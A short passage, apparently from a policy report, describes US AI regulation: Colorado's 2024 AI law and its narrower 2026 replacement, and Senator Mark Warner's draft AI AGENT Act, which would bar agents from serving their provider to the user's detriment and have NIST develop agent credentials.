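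American proposals are less advanced. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. The American proposal that comes closest to a federal duty of loyalty is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider "to the detriment of the user" and have the FTC keep a register of trusted providers. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to develop credentials that stores could use to verify an agent, but it would not require providers to adopt them, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out.
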